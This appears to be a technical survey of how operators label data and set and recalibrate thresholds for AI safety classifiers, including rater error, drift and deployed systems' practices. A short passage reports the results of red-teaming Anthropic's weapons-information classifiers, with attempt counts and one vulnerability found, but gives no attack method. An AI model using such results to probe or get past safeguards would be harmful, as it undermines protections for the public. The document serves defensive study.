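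Poletto and colleagues also tested whether best–worst answers train a better classifier. To turn the answers into yes or no labels, they had to choose a cut-off, and their choice changed the number of tweets labelled hateful from as many as 1,782 to as few as 153. Their classifier's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.644 at the lowest cut-off, compared with 0.627 for direct labels. It was 0.601 at the cut-off where the number of hateful tweets was closest to the number under direct labelling. The researchers scored each classifier against labels from its own scheme, so the small gain at the lowest cut-off may only mean that a more balanced dataset is easier to predict.

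### Carelessness, unclear policy and real differences of view

The formulas above treat every disagreement as a random error. Majority voting works well when that is true. If three raters each independently mislabel 10% of messages, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. With a 20% error rate, a majority of three is wrong on 10.4% of messages and a majority of five on 5.8%.

Asking raters the same question twice shows how much of their disagreement comes from carelessness. Kiritchenko and Mohammad asked workers to rate 180 terms twice, and 37% of the repeated ratings differed from the first, by an average of 1.3 points on the nine-point scale. Zhao and colleagues showed each expert 30 pairs twice, and each gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. If safety raters agreed with their own earlier labels 95% of the time but with each other only 80% of the time, carelessness would explain only about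 5 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement. The true share could be somewhat larger, because people may remember their first answer.

An unclear policy leads several raters to make the same error. For example, a user asks how to make a weapon and the chatbot refuses. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that this exchange can be safe under BeaverTails' rules, which are based on whether the answer removes the risk, but harmful under rules based on the user's intent. If the instructions don't say which rule applies, a majority vote gives the raters' most common guess, which may not be what the operator intended. Adding raters only makes the vote more likely to return that guess.

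One missing rule can affect many decisions. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule that a chatbot's agreement to help with a harmful request counts as harmful, even if the answer contains nothing dangerous. On PKU-SafeRLHF, two classifiers trained without this rule had a detection rate about 12 percentage points lower for the harm it covers than for the harm they had learned to recognise. Raters who have not seen the rule may well make the same mistake, in which case their labels would not reveal the classifiers' error.

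Training can help when raters understand the rule but lack the skill to apply it. Sun and colleagues asked five people whether a computer-planned driving path introduced a danger that an expert driver's path avoided. Three were researchers on the project, and their kappa was 0.71 across 151 scenes, excluding any they marked as unsure. The other two were less consistent because they found it hard to picture how the car would move. The researchers had also developed the test together, so some of their agreement may come from shared assumptions.

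Other disagreements remain even when raters read carefully and have clear instructions. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) draws on interviews with seven people who had experienced online hate speech or studied it. It identifies eight factors people consider when judging hate speech, including who is speaking, who the target is and what the speaker intended. Two attentive raters can weigh these factors differently and reach opposite verdicts.

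A majority vote hides such differences. Suppose 40% of the public would call each of 1,000 messages harmful. A large enough panel would label almost every message harmless, although the average person would object to 400 of them. A panel of only three random people would label about 35% of the messages harmful, and a second panel of three would often choose different messages.

When people truly disagree, an operator can keep the share of "harmful" answers instead of reducing it to one label. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) breaks hate speech into several simpler questions and combines the answers into a continuous score, using a model that accounts for each rater's perspective. Someone still has to decide what score should trigger blocking. If the operator only wants to enforce a written policy, a trained reviewer can settle what the policy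 means, but choosing the policy still requires deciding whose views should count.

### When most "harmful" labels are wrong

Small error rates do much more damage when harmful messages are rare. Suppose raters label 90% of harmful messages as harmful (their sensitivity) and 98% of harmless ones as harmless (their specificity). In 10,000 messages with a 1% base rate of harm, they correctly label 90 of the 100 harmful messages but also mark 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones as harmful. Of the 288 messages they call harmful, 69% are harmless. Labelling a million messages with the same base rate and error rates would give the same percentage.

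Percent agreement would not reveal the problem. Two such raters making independent mistakes would agree on 96% of messages, because nearly all messages are harmless and both raters clear most of them. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.27.

These errors push the threshold down. Under the order-statistic rule, the operator collects 59 messages labelled harmful and sets the threshold at their lowest score. On average, only about 18 of the 59 are really harmful. If the raters' mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's scores, the other 41 are a random sample of harmless traffic. On average, only 1 in 42 harmless messages would score below the lowest of these 41, so the system would block about 98% of harmless traffic.

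In practice, raters' mistakes probably cluster on messages that the classifier also scores as likely harmful, such as those containing violent words. If all the false labels fell within the highest-scoring fifth of harmless traffic, the system would block about 20% of harmless messages, still ten times the false alarm rate at the original threshold of 0.7.

A larger sample would not fix this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong miss rate. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier actually misses 10% of harmful messages. If raters' mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's scores, the operator would find 9 of the 90 correctly labelled harmful messages below the threshold, along with 194 of the 198 harmless messages wrongly labelled harmful. The apparent miss rate would be 70%.

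The 10 harmful messages that raters overlook cause the opposite problem. If all 10 have low scores, a threshold that misses 5% of the other 90 would miss 14.5% of all 100 harmful messages. The two kinds of error do not reliably cancel out, because they depend on different messages.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a rare disease is. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true share from the observed one:

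true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula subtracts the expected false labels, then scales up for the harmful messages that raters overlooked. Here the observed share is 2.88%, so the correction gives

(0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 1%

The correction removes the bias but increases the variance. If *q* is the observed share and *n* the number of labels, the variance is

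q(1 − q) / [n × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²]

In this example, the variance of the corrected estimate is 3.6 times what it would be with perfect raters, so the correction would need 36,000 labels to match the precision of 10,000 perfect ones. With 10,000 imperfect labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.4%.

This interval assumes that the operator knows the raters' error rates exactly. If the operator used a specificity of 97.5% instead of the true 98%, the estimate would fall from 1% to 0.43%, and at 97% it would be negative. Measuring specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 messages known to be harmless. With only 1,000 messages, the uncertainty in the final estimate would grow to about one percentage point either way, as large as the base rate.

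The correction is even less useful for the miss rate. The classifier allows 9,712 messages, of which 10 are harmful. Raters would mark about 203 of the allowed messages as harmful, and the correction would reduce that to an estimate of 10. But even with known error rates, the 95% margin of error would be about 31 messages, so the operator could not tell whether the classifier missed no harmful messages or 40. The formula also corrects only the total, not individual labels, so it can't identify which of the 203 messages are harmful or supply the 59 correct examples that the order-statistic rule needs.

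### More messages, more raters or experts

Suppose that an operator can pay for 9,000 ordinary judgements. Raters have the same error rates as above and make mistakes independently. An expert costs five times as much per judgement and, optimistically, makes no mistakes. The table shows the average results at a 1% base rate:

| Plan | Messages read | Harmful messages found | False "harmful" labels | Harmful messages overlooked |
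|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater per message | 9,000 | 81 | 178 | 10% |
| Three raters per message, majority vote | 3,000 | 29 | 4 | 3% |
| One rater, then two more for flagged messages | 8,510 | 76 | 7 | 11% |
| One expert per message | 1,800 | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| One rater, then an expert for flagged messages | 7,870 | 71 | 0 | 10% |

Only the last plan supplies 59 correct examples and no false ones. Sending flagged messages to an expert is cheap because raters flag fewer than 3% of messages. Asking three people to read every message spends most of the extra money on obviously harmless messages. The third plan costs less per message than full majority voting and removes most false labels, but one remaining false label with a low score could lower the threshold.

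Under the last plan, raters still overlook 10% of harmful messages. An expert who read the messages that raters had cleared would find one harmful message in about 970. The classifier's scores can narrow the search. If raters' oversights are unrelated to the scores, 9 in 10 overlooked messages will score above 0.7, and an expert who reads only the cleared messages above that score will find one harmful message in about 23. This search would not recover subtle harm that both the raters and the classifier miss, so a certificate based on these labels covers only the kinds of harm that the reviewers can recognise.

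The best plan also depends on the base rate and the purpose. If half the messages in a test set are harmful, assigning one rater to each of 9,000 messages gives an estimate of the harmful share with less than half the variance of assigning three raters to each of 3,000, after correction for known errors. At a 1% base rate, the two plans are almost equally precise. For ranking items, repeating judgements may work as well as adding new comparisons. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found about the same reliability whether they collected more answers for each group of four terms or spread the same number of answers over more groups.

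Extra raters help much less when their errors are shared. Suppose half of the false "harmful" labels come from a badly worded rule that leads every rater to mislabel the same 1% of harmless messages. With three raters per message, the majority would wrongly mark about 102 of 9,900 harmless messages as harmful, instead of the 12 expected if all errors were independent. Rewriting the rule would remove 99 of those errors without requiring more judgements.

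## Evidence on drift: raters, policies and traffic that change

A certificate describes the raters, the policy and the traffic as they were when the operator collected the labels. Each of them can change afterwards, and each change breaks a different assumption:

| What changes | Assumption it breaks | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' standards | Every label means the same thing | It rests on a mixture of standards |
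| Written policy | The labels follow the policy now in force | It covers an outdated definition of harm |
| Traffic | The sample resembles new messages | The true miss rate may exceed the certified limit |

Software that monitors only messages and scores may detect a change in traffic, but it can't detect a change in raters or policy, because neither alters the messages or scores.

### Wider categories when examples become rare

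Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a long series of items and asked the same yes or no question about each. For half of the people, clear examples became rare partway through. For the rest, the mix stayed the same. The three main experiments were:

| Question | People | Items judged | Share of target items, start to end |
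|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dot blue? | 21 | 1,000 | 50% to 6% |
| Is this face a threat? | 48 | 800 | 50% to 6% |
| Should researchers be allowed to run this study? | 84 | 240 | 33% to 4% |

As blue dots became rare, people started to call purplish dots blue. As threatening faces became rare, they saw more neutral faces as threats, and as unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching. People who saw a constant mix didn't change their answers.

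Four more experiments with dots tested whether the effect could be removed or reversed. It persisted when people were warned that blue dots would become less common, when they were told to stay consistent, when the five most consistent people were promised a $10 bonus, and when the drop was sudden instead of gradual. It reversed when blue dots became more common, and people called fewer ambiguous dots blue.

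The experiment with proposals is the closest to moderation, because people read short texts and decided what to forbid. They had no written policy, though, and their standard might have shifted less with one. Levari and colleagues also report the shifts as curves and model coefficients, from which an operator can't tell how many extra false labels to expect.

### Replications and objections

Later evidence mostly supports the dot experiment. The conference abstract *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two further experiments that found the same shift in colour judgements. In March 2026 the researcher Lukas Roeseler commented on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page proposing new replications, that he had reproduced the original analysis but that a student of his had failed to replicate the experiment online. He didn't give the sample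 size. The online setting can't fully explain the failure, because Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found the effect in 51 online participants in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*.

The evidence is weaker for social judgements. In 2022 Devine and colleagues found that women who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to call ambiguous bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking repeated the experiment with 201 women, compared with 419 in the original study, and found no significant effect. It doesn't consider this strong evidence against the effect, because the experiment rarely showed the bodies people found most ambiguous.

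Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question whether the effect is universal, since researchers found it in judgements of women's bodies but not of men's. They also describe a 2022 experiment by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category came to include more extreme examples, which kept the ambiguous items at the same relative position in the range. This suggests that the effect depends on a shift in that position. If so, a review queue that loses its worst messages could change raters' standards more than one that loses mild and severe harm equally.

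### Feedback can reverse the shift

Radiologists and baggage screeners tend to make the opposite error and miss more targets when targets are rare. Lyu and colleagues tested whether feedback explains the difference. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without it, and in both cases the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. People widened what counted as blue when they got no feedback, as in the original experiments, but narrowed it when they got feedback and even missed some clearly blue dots. A second experiment with 48 people and abstract shapes gave similar results, except that people who did the feedback condition first didn't widen the category afterwards.

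This is probably because people respond to different signals with and without feedback. Without it, they notice that they rarely answer "yes" and may suspect they have become too strict about what counts. With it, they learn that most of their mistakes are false alarms, since nearly all the items are harmless, and they become more reluctant to answer "yes".

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, measured a large narrowing effect on images of blood cells. Students practised with feedback, then judged cells without it, knowing what share was cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Under majority voting, the miss rate rose as panels grew from one person to seven, because voting helps only if most people are right.

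Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a commercial labelling platform, where workers see unlabelled images mixed with test images that have known answers. The share of unlabelled images showing cancerous cells was always 20%. Raising that share among the test images from 20% to 50% reduced misses. Asking workers for a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer also helped, as did correcting the pooled probabilities against the test images.

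### What a better filter does to reviewers

Improving a classifier leaves fewer harmful messages in the allowed traffic that reviewers check. Suppose reviewers read the 9,712 allowed messages in the running example, recognise all 10 harmful ones, and wrongly mark 0.5% of the harmless ones, about 49, so they report 59 harmful messages. A better classifier then lets through only 5 harmful messages, but the reviewers widen their idea of harm and wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones, about 97. They now report 102, so the system appears to be getting worse although the real number of misses has halved.

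Narrowing hides failures instead. If reviewers recognised only half of the 10 missed messages but all 90 blocked ones, the operator would calculate a miss rate of 5 in 95, or 5.3%, when the true rate is 10%.

The same thing could happen without any change to the classifier if raters move between queues. In the running example, 31% of blocked messages are harmful, compared with only 0.1% of allowed ones. That is a much larger fall than in any of these experiments. An operator who labels high-scoring and low-scoring messages at different rates should therefore shuffle them into one queue, so that raters don't judge each group by a different standard.

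### Asking the same rater twice

Repeated items can reveal drift, but few projects seem to use them this way. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reported that no earlier hate-speech project was known to have checked whether raters gave the same item the same label twice. The repeat ratings described in the previous section measured general inconsistency, not whether standards had moved in one direction.

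To detect drift, an operator has to check which way a rater's labels change. Suppose a rater labels 200 messages again after three months and changes 20 labels. If 10 changed from harmless to harmful and 10 changed back, the rater is inconsistent but no stricter. If 17 became harmful and only 3 became harmless, the rater's standard has probably moved, because random changes would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.3% of the time.

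Staff turnover can also cause drift, even if each rater's standards stay the same. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators all agreed on 62% of items in one round. In the next round, which included a newcomer, full agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. If an operator replaced a rater like the returning annotators with one like the newcomer, the measured rate of harm could double without any change in traffic.

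### Whether comparisons resist drift

No study appears to have directly tested whether item comparisons resist drift better than direct labels in safety work. The Bradley–Terry model gives a reason to expect that they do. If a rater becomes stricter about everything, both messages in a pair seem more harmful by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. But if the rater becomes stricter only about swearing, comparisons between messages with and without swearing will change too.

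The closest evidence suggests that comparisons can also shift when the mix of examples changes. In the colour experiments from *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, described above, people also judged similarity among sets of three colours, without naming any category. Perceived similarity differed depending on whether the colours came equally from both categories or 90% from one. This doesn't show that people would reverse their answers about which message is more harmful.

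Researchers could test this simply and directly by repeating the experiment with proposals. Half the participants would label single proposals and half would choose the worse of two, and both groups would see the same ambiguous proposals at the start and end.

### When the policy changes

A new rule can immediately expose a gap in a classifier. The rule that Sandoval and Topcu added, described earlier, left two classifiers about 12 percentage points worse at detecting the harm it covers. WildGuard, whose training included a similar rule, caught 91% of that harm. Sandoval and Topcu also trained a small correction layer on examples labelled under the new policy. On one dataset, it brought the first two classifiers to within 1.8 points of their detection rate for familiar harm. On the second, detection improved but a gap remained.

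Adding a rule to the policy puts more of the old labels in doubt than removing one. Suppose the operator has 5,900 labeled messages, 59 of them harmful. If the new policy removes a rule, the harmless messages are still harmless, so raters need to recheck only the 59. If 10 of those are no longer harmful, finding 10 replacements takes about 1,200 new random labels. If the policy adds a rule, the 59 are still harmful, but any of the other 5,841 messages might now be harmful. Rechecking them all takes almost as much work as a new certificate. A language model could pick out the likely candidates, but any harmful message it missed would stay labeled harmless.

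### When the traffic changes

New kinds of harm can raise the miss rate. Sandoval and Topcu simulated this by taking traffic filtered by Llama-Guard-3 and gradually adding one unfamiliar category of harm, up to 30% of items. Across ten categories, the classifier let harmful items through at rates from 10.5% to 40.9%.

Their monitor estimated how often the classifier was wrong from its internal state, without new labels. It raised an alarm in all 100 runs with added harm, by which point the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of the 90 runs with no added harm. A simpler monitor that compared score distributions detected all 100 changes slightly later and raised no false alarms.

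After an alarm, the system retrained its correction layer on 300 new labels at a time, up to four times, and tested the result on another 300. This brought performance back to within 5 points of its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases, using a median of 600 labels and a maximum of 1,500. Only 44 of the 79 repairs improved detection on the test items, and the median gain was 1.4 points, less than the margin of error for a single repair.

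This result isn't a sound basis for budgeting 600 human labels, because a language model supplied the labels and the datasets contained far more harmful content than ordinary traffic does. Sandoval and Topcu also say they haven't tested their method on drift in live traffic, where changes may be less abrupt and harder to tell apart.

### The cost of noticing

Suppose the miss rate has risen from 5% to 10%, and the operator wants an 80% chance of noticing, with at most a 5% chance of an alarm if nothing has changed. The usual formula for the number of harmful examples is

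n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / 0.05]² ≈ 150

At a 1% base rate, finding 150 harmful examples takes about 15,000 random labels, or 125 hours of labeling at half a minute each. The formula slightly underestimates the number of examples needed, because misses come in whole numbers. With 150 examples, the operator would raise an alarm at 13 misses and notice the change about 75% of the time. An exact test with 80% power needs about 170 examples.

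Smaller changes take many more labels to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7.5% takes about 540 harmful examples, or 54,000 labels, while detecting a rise to 15% takes only about 50 examples. Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. An operator who tested every month at the 5% significance level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Detecting a doubled miss rate therefore costs about two and a half times as much as a new certificate from 59 harmful examples. If labeling random samples is the only way to check, it makes more sense to set a new threshold on a schedule than to wait for proof that the old one has failed. With only 59 examples, though, the new threshold will be strict.

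### How often to recalibrate

The best schedule depends on how fast traffic changes. By the rule from Bista and colleagues given earlier, a shift of ε in harmful traffic can raise the miss-rate limit by ε. Suppose harmful traffic shifts by at most 1 percentage point a month and the operator wants to stay below 5% throughout. The certificate has to start with a stricter target, and a longer interval requires a stricter one:

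| Recalibrate every | Target to certify | Harmful examples | Average labels per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 74 | 7,400 |
| 2 months | 3% | 99 | 4,950 |
| 3 months | 2% | 149 | 4,970 |
| 4 months | 1% | 299 | 7,480 |

The cheapest schedule uses about half of the 5% allowance for drift. If traffic shifted twice as fast, the best interval would be half as long and the monthly cost about twice as high. Operators rarely know how fast harmful traffic is changing, however, and a sudden attack can use up the whole allowance in a day. A fixed schedule therefore works best with a monitor for sudden changes in the messages.

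### Cheaper remedies and their limits

Anchor items are messages with settled labels that the operator mixes into each batch. They are a cheap way to detect changes in raters, because the operator already knows which ones are harmful. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of harmful messages that raters miss takes about 150 labels on harmful anchors, compared with 15,000 labels without anchors. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in false "harmful" labels takes about 800 harmless anchors.

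The anchors should include borderline messages. In the dot experiments, answers changed mainly in the middle of the range, so a set of obvious cases might not reveal the shift at all. Raters may also remember anchors they have seen before. Adding 150 harmful anchors to a batch of 5,900 random messages would raise the harmful share from 1% to about 3.5%. Given the results of Epping and colleagues, that might reduce misses, but it could also make the batch less representative of raters' usual work.

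Giving recent labels more weight lets a threshold follow gradual changes in traffic, but it doesn't provide fresher evidence than weighting only the latest labels equally, for the same statistical precision. Suppose an operator buys 500 random labels a week, which contain about 5 harmful messages. The last 59 harmful examples then cover about 12 weeks and are 6 weeks old on average. Halving the weight of each example every four weeks gives about the same precision, and the weighted average age is also about 6 weeks. The order-statistic certificate doesn't apply to weighted examples.

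An online update changes the threshold after every harmful example:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (0.05 − miss)

Here *miss* is 1 if the classifier allowed the message and 0 if it blocked it, and η controls the size of each step. With η = 0.05, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.0475 and a correct block raises it by 0.0025, so 19 correct blocks cancel one miss. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average miss rate over time must approach 5%, no matter how the traffic changes. Guaranteeing an average within 5 points of that target takes about 420 harmful examples, or 42,000 random labels. The guarantee covers only the average over the whole period, so the miss rate at the current threshold could be much higher.

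| Remedy | Main use | Labels in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled new certificate | Changes in traffic or policy | 5,900 each time |
| Anchor items | Changes in raters | 150 to 800 per check |
| Weighting recent labels | Gradual changes in traffic | 500 a week |
| Online updates | Gradual changes in traffic | About 42,000 for an average within 5 points |

Apart from anchors, all of these treat new labels as correct. If raters gradually become stricter, the threshold will follow them.

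### When preferences between thresholds change

People may also come to prefer a different mix of errors, for instance after a publicised failure. The preference matrix is fixed in ordinary dueling bandits but can change over time in non-stationary ones, where regret is measured against the best option at each moment.

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, prove that regret then grows at most roughly in proportion to

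√(S × K × T)

where *S* is the number of changes, *K* the number of options and *T* the number of comparisons. They leave out logarithmic factors. Four times as many changes therefore double the bound. For gradual change, they prove a separate bound of about V^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where *V* measures the total amount of change.

With ten options and one change every 1,000 comparisons, the first bound allows an average regret of about 0.1 per comparison, ignoring constants. That is like always showing options that lose to the current best by 60 to 40. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce this average, because the number of changes grows in proportion.

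Earlier methods also needed to know the number of changes in advance. *ANACONDA* (2022) criticises this assumption as highly impractical and tries to remove it. The paper also argues that counting every change is too pessimistic. For example, the best setting may stay the same when people change their minds about the two worst.

For an operator choosing along a single range of thresholds, it is simpler to have a judge repeat the 15-question binary search every month with up-to-date error counts.

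## Deployed systems: reported label counts, prices and a worked budget

Companies that run safety classifiers publish more about their training labels than about the labels they use to set thresholds. The thresholds they describe are based on refusal rates, score percentiles or weighted errors, and none has a certified limit on the miss rate. At the prices assumed below, certifying a threshold in the running example costs about $3,300 each time. The annual cost depends more on how often the operator repeats the certification than on rater error.

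### Labels for training

In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) on OpenAI's moderation team described an early use of active selection on real traffic. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm, so they labeled some items chosen at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

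To test this mixture, they started with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production samples and labelled about 2,000 of them. The table shows how often the labelled items were undesired:

| Category | Random selection | Active selection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% | 12 times |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 times |
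| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 times |
| Hate that threatens or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 times |

With the 22-fold increase, still only about one in 150 labelled items was threatening. Three rounds would find roughly 40 threatening items, compared with two under random selection. Those 40 are useful for training, but an operator can't use them directly to measure the miss rate, because the method favours items that the classifier already scores as more likely to be threatening.

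Google reported a far larger saving for models that detect unsafe ads. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a process that works in rounds:

1. A language model labels a large collection of ads, for example as clickbait or benign.
2. Software groups similar ads within each class and looks for clickbait groups that overlap with benign ones.
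3. Within each overlap, it picks pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to experts.
4. Some of the experts' labels train the next version of the model, and the rest measure how well it agrees with the experts.
5. The process stops when the model agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other, or when it stops improving.

Krause and Chang tested two small Gemini models on two tasks. They trained each model once on crowd labels and once on the experts' labels, and measured agreement by kappa:

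| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd labels for training | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Expert-labelled items for training | 400–450 | about 250 |
| Expert-labelled items for evaluation | about 250 | about 150 |
| Agreement between experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Agreement between crowd and experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd → expert labels | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
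| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd → expert labels | 0.36 → 0.56 | 0.23 → 0.38 |

The smaller model did about as well with the expert labels as with the crowd labels, and the larger one did better with the expert labels. Going from 100,000 items to between 250 and 450 is a 220- to 400-fold reduction, not the three orders of magnitude the post claims. The 10,000-fold figure refers to larger production models, for which the post gives no data. About 5% of the crowd data was positive, compared with about 40% of the expert data, so the number of positive examples fell by a factor of only 28 to 50.

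This comparison changed the choice of ads, the raters' skill and the class balance all at once. Krause and Chang say they needed a kappa above about 0.8 between experts to beat crowd data reliably, which suggests label quality accounts for much of the gain. Having experts label 400 random ads would have helped separate the effects. The evaluation sets were also small. With 150 items, a kappa of 0.38 has a margin of error of about ±0.15.

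How much money the new process saves depends on what experts cost. If two experts judged every item, the easier task took about 1,300 expert judgements for training and evaluation. An expert judgement could then cost up to 77 times as much as a crowd label before the new process became more expensive. As with OpenAI's selection, the resulting labels can't be used to measure the miss rate directly.

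A large model can also reduce the number of human labels needed by labelling data for a smaller model. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, used this method at Google to catch ads that are offensive only next to a particular search, such as a "night out" dress shown to someone looking for a child's graduation dress. They trained a large model on several thousand human-labelled examples, then used it to label millions more for the small model that runs in production.

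In a live test, the small model cut offensive pairings by more than 80% compared with an older classifier, at the same false alarm rate. A third model judged the results, so the 80% figure is only as reliable as that model. Kumar and colleagues mention a human-labelled test set but don't give its size. Their deployed filter blocks about 1 in 10,000 offers. If offensive pairings were that rare, finding 59 of them by random sampling would take about 590,000 labels, which helps explain why the team used a model to judge the results.

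### How AI developers set their thresholds

Anthropic has set thresholds by limiting how often a classifier refuses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe classifiers that protect Claude models from attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In most of their tests, they set the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

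An operator can set the refusal threshold without human labels by scoring 100,000 conversations and using the 100th-highest score as the threshold. The system then refuses 100 of these conversations, so it wrongly refuses at most 0.1% of them.

But limiting refusals doesn't limit how many harmful messages the system misses. In the running example, where 1% of traffic is harmful, a system that blocked 0.1% of traffic would stop at most 10 of every 100 harmful messages. The rule makes more sense for weapons-related requests, which are presumably much rarer than that.

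The refusal rate also depended on the traffic. Two of Anthropic's systems, both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. An operator can correct such differences by using recent logs to reset the threshold, again without labels.

In some of the systems, a classifier that uses little compute screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. In one such system, Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged "the vast majority" of examples from internal red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards. They don't give an exact figure. That threshold sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

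Anthropic's evidence about misses comes mainly from red-teaming. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, 35 times the labelling time in the running example. They made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. Red-teaming shows how hard it is for determined attackers to get through, but it can't replace a miss rate measured on the harmful messages that users actually send.

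*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of these safeguards, measured refusals on 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's service. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Google DeepMind used labelled examples of both harmful and harmless requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of false alarm and miss rates on validation data, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary requests.

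Those weights serve the same purpose as the trade-off inferred from comparing operating points, although here the developers chose them. The rule picks the best threshold in the sample and adds no safety margin, like the empirical rule that went over budget about half the time in Messoudi and Mansar's experiments. Kramár and colleagues deliberately used different kinds of data for validation and testing, so their test results at least include some effects of changing traffic.

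They also tried two thresholds. The probe alone classified cases with very low or very high scores, and a language model classified the rest. When the language model handled about 8% of cases, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

*SIRF* (2026) describes a content-risk system in industrial use that acts automatically on items it classifies as bad with high confidence, releases those it classifies as good with high confidence, and leaves the rest to an existing process. The system sets each cutoff at a high percentile of the scores for that class. Automatic action against bad items covers about 10% of the cases that reach the model. The company withholds the cutoff values, exact volumes and confidence intervals, so outsiders can't calculate how many labels support the cutoffs.

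### Labels for audits

Because overall agreement means little when harm is rare, Markov and colleagues audited 20 items in each category they checked, 10 that raters had labelled undesired and 10 that the model gave a probability above 50%. The first 10 can reveal items wrongly labelled undesired, and the second 10 can reveal some of the harm that raters overlooked. The audit misses harmful items that raters labelled safe and the model scored at 50% or below.

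They also looked for wrong labels in the training data by splitting it in two, training a model on each half and using that model to check the other half. Auditors reviewed some of the disagreements. If more than 30% of these were labelling mistakes, raters relabelled all the disputed items.

Other audits measure how much harm users see. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) explains how YouTube uses weighted samples to estimate how common rule-breaking videos are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of how Pinterest estimates each day what share of all views went to content that breaks a given policy.

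Their system selects items with probability proportional to views multiplied by a classifier's risk score, then corrects for the unequal selection probabilities. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as selecting by views alone. Typical samples range from 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy. Samples of this size can detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% between weekly averages, if errors on different days are independent.

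Relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimates worse. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, multiplying by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, which would otherwise take more than three times as many labels. Multiplying by the square of the score narrowed it by about a further 15%. With the fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the score itself, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

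A language model supplies nearly all of Pinterest's labels. Before using it for a policy, the company checks the model's estimates against majority votes of three human reviewers, and people continue to check a random subsample afterward. Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction only once the model's false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share of violations.

Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, compared possible labellers on a set of adult content that experts had judged. The paper doesn't give the size of this set. The table shows differences from a single non-expert reviewer, in percentage points:

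| Labeller | Share of violations caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced instructions | +13.5 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5, instructions to limit false alarms | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced instructions | +22.5 | +47.7 |

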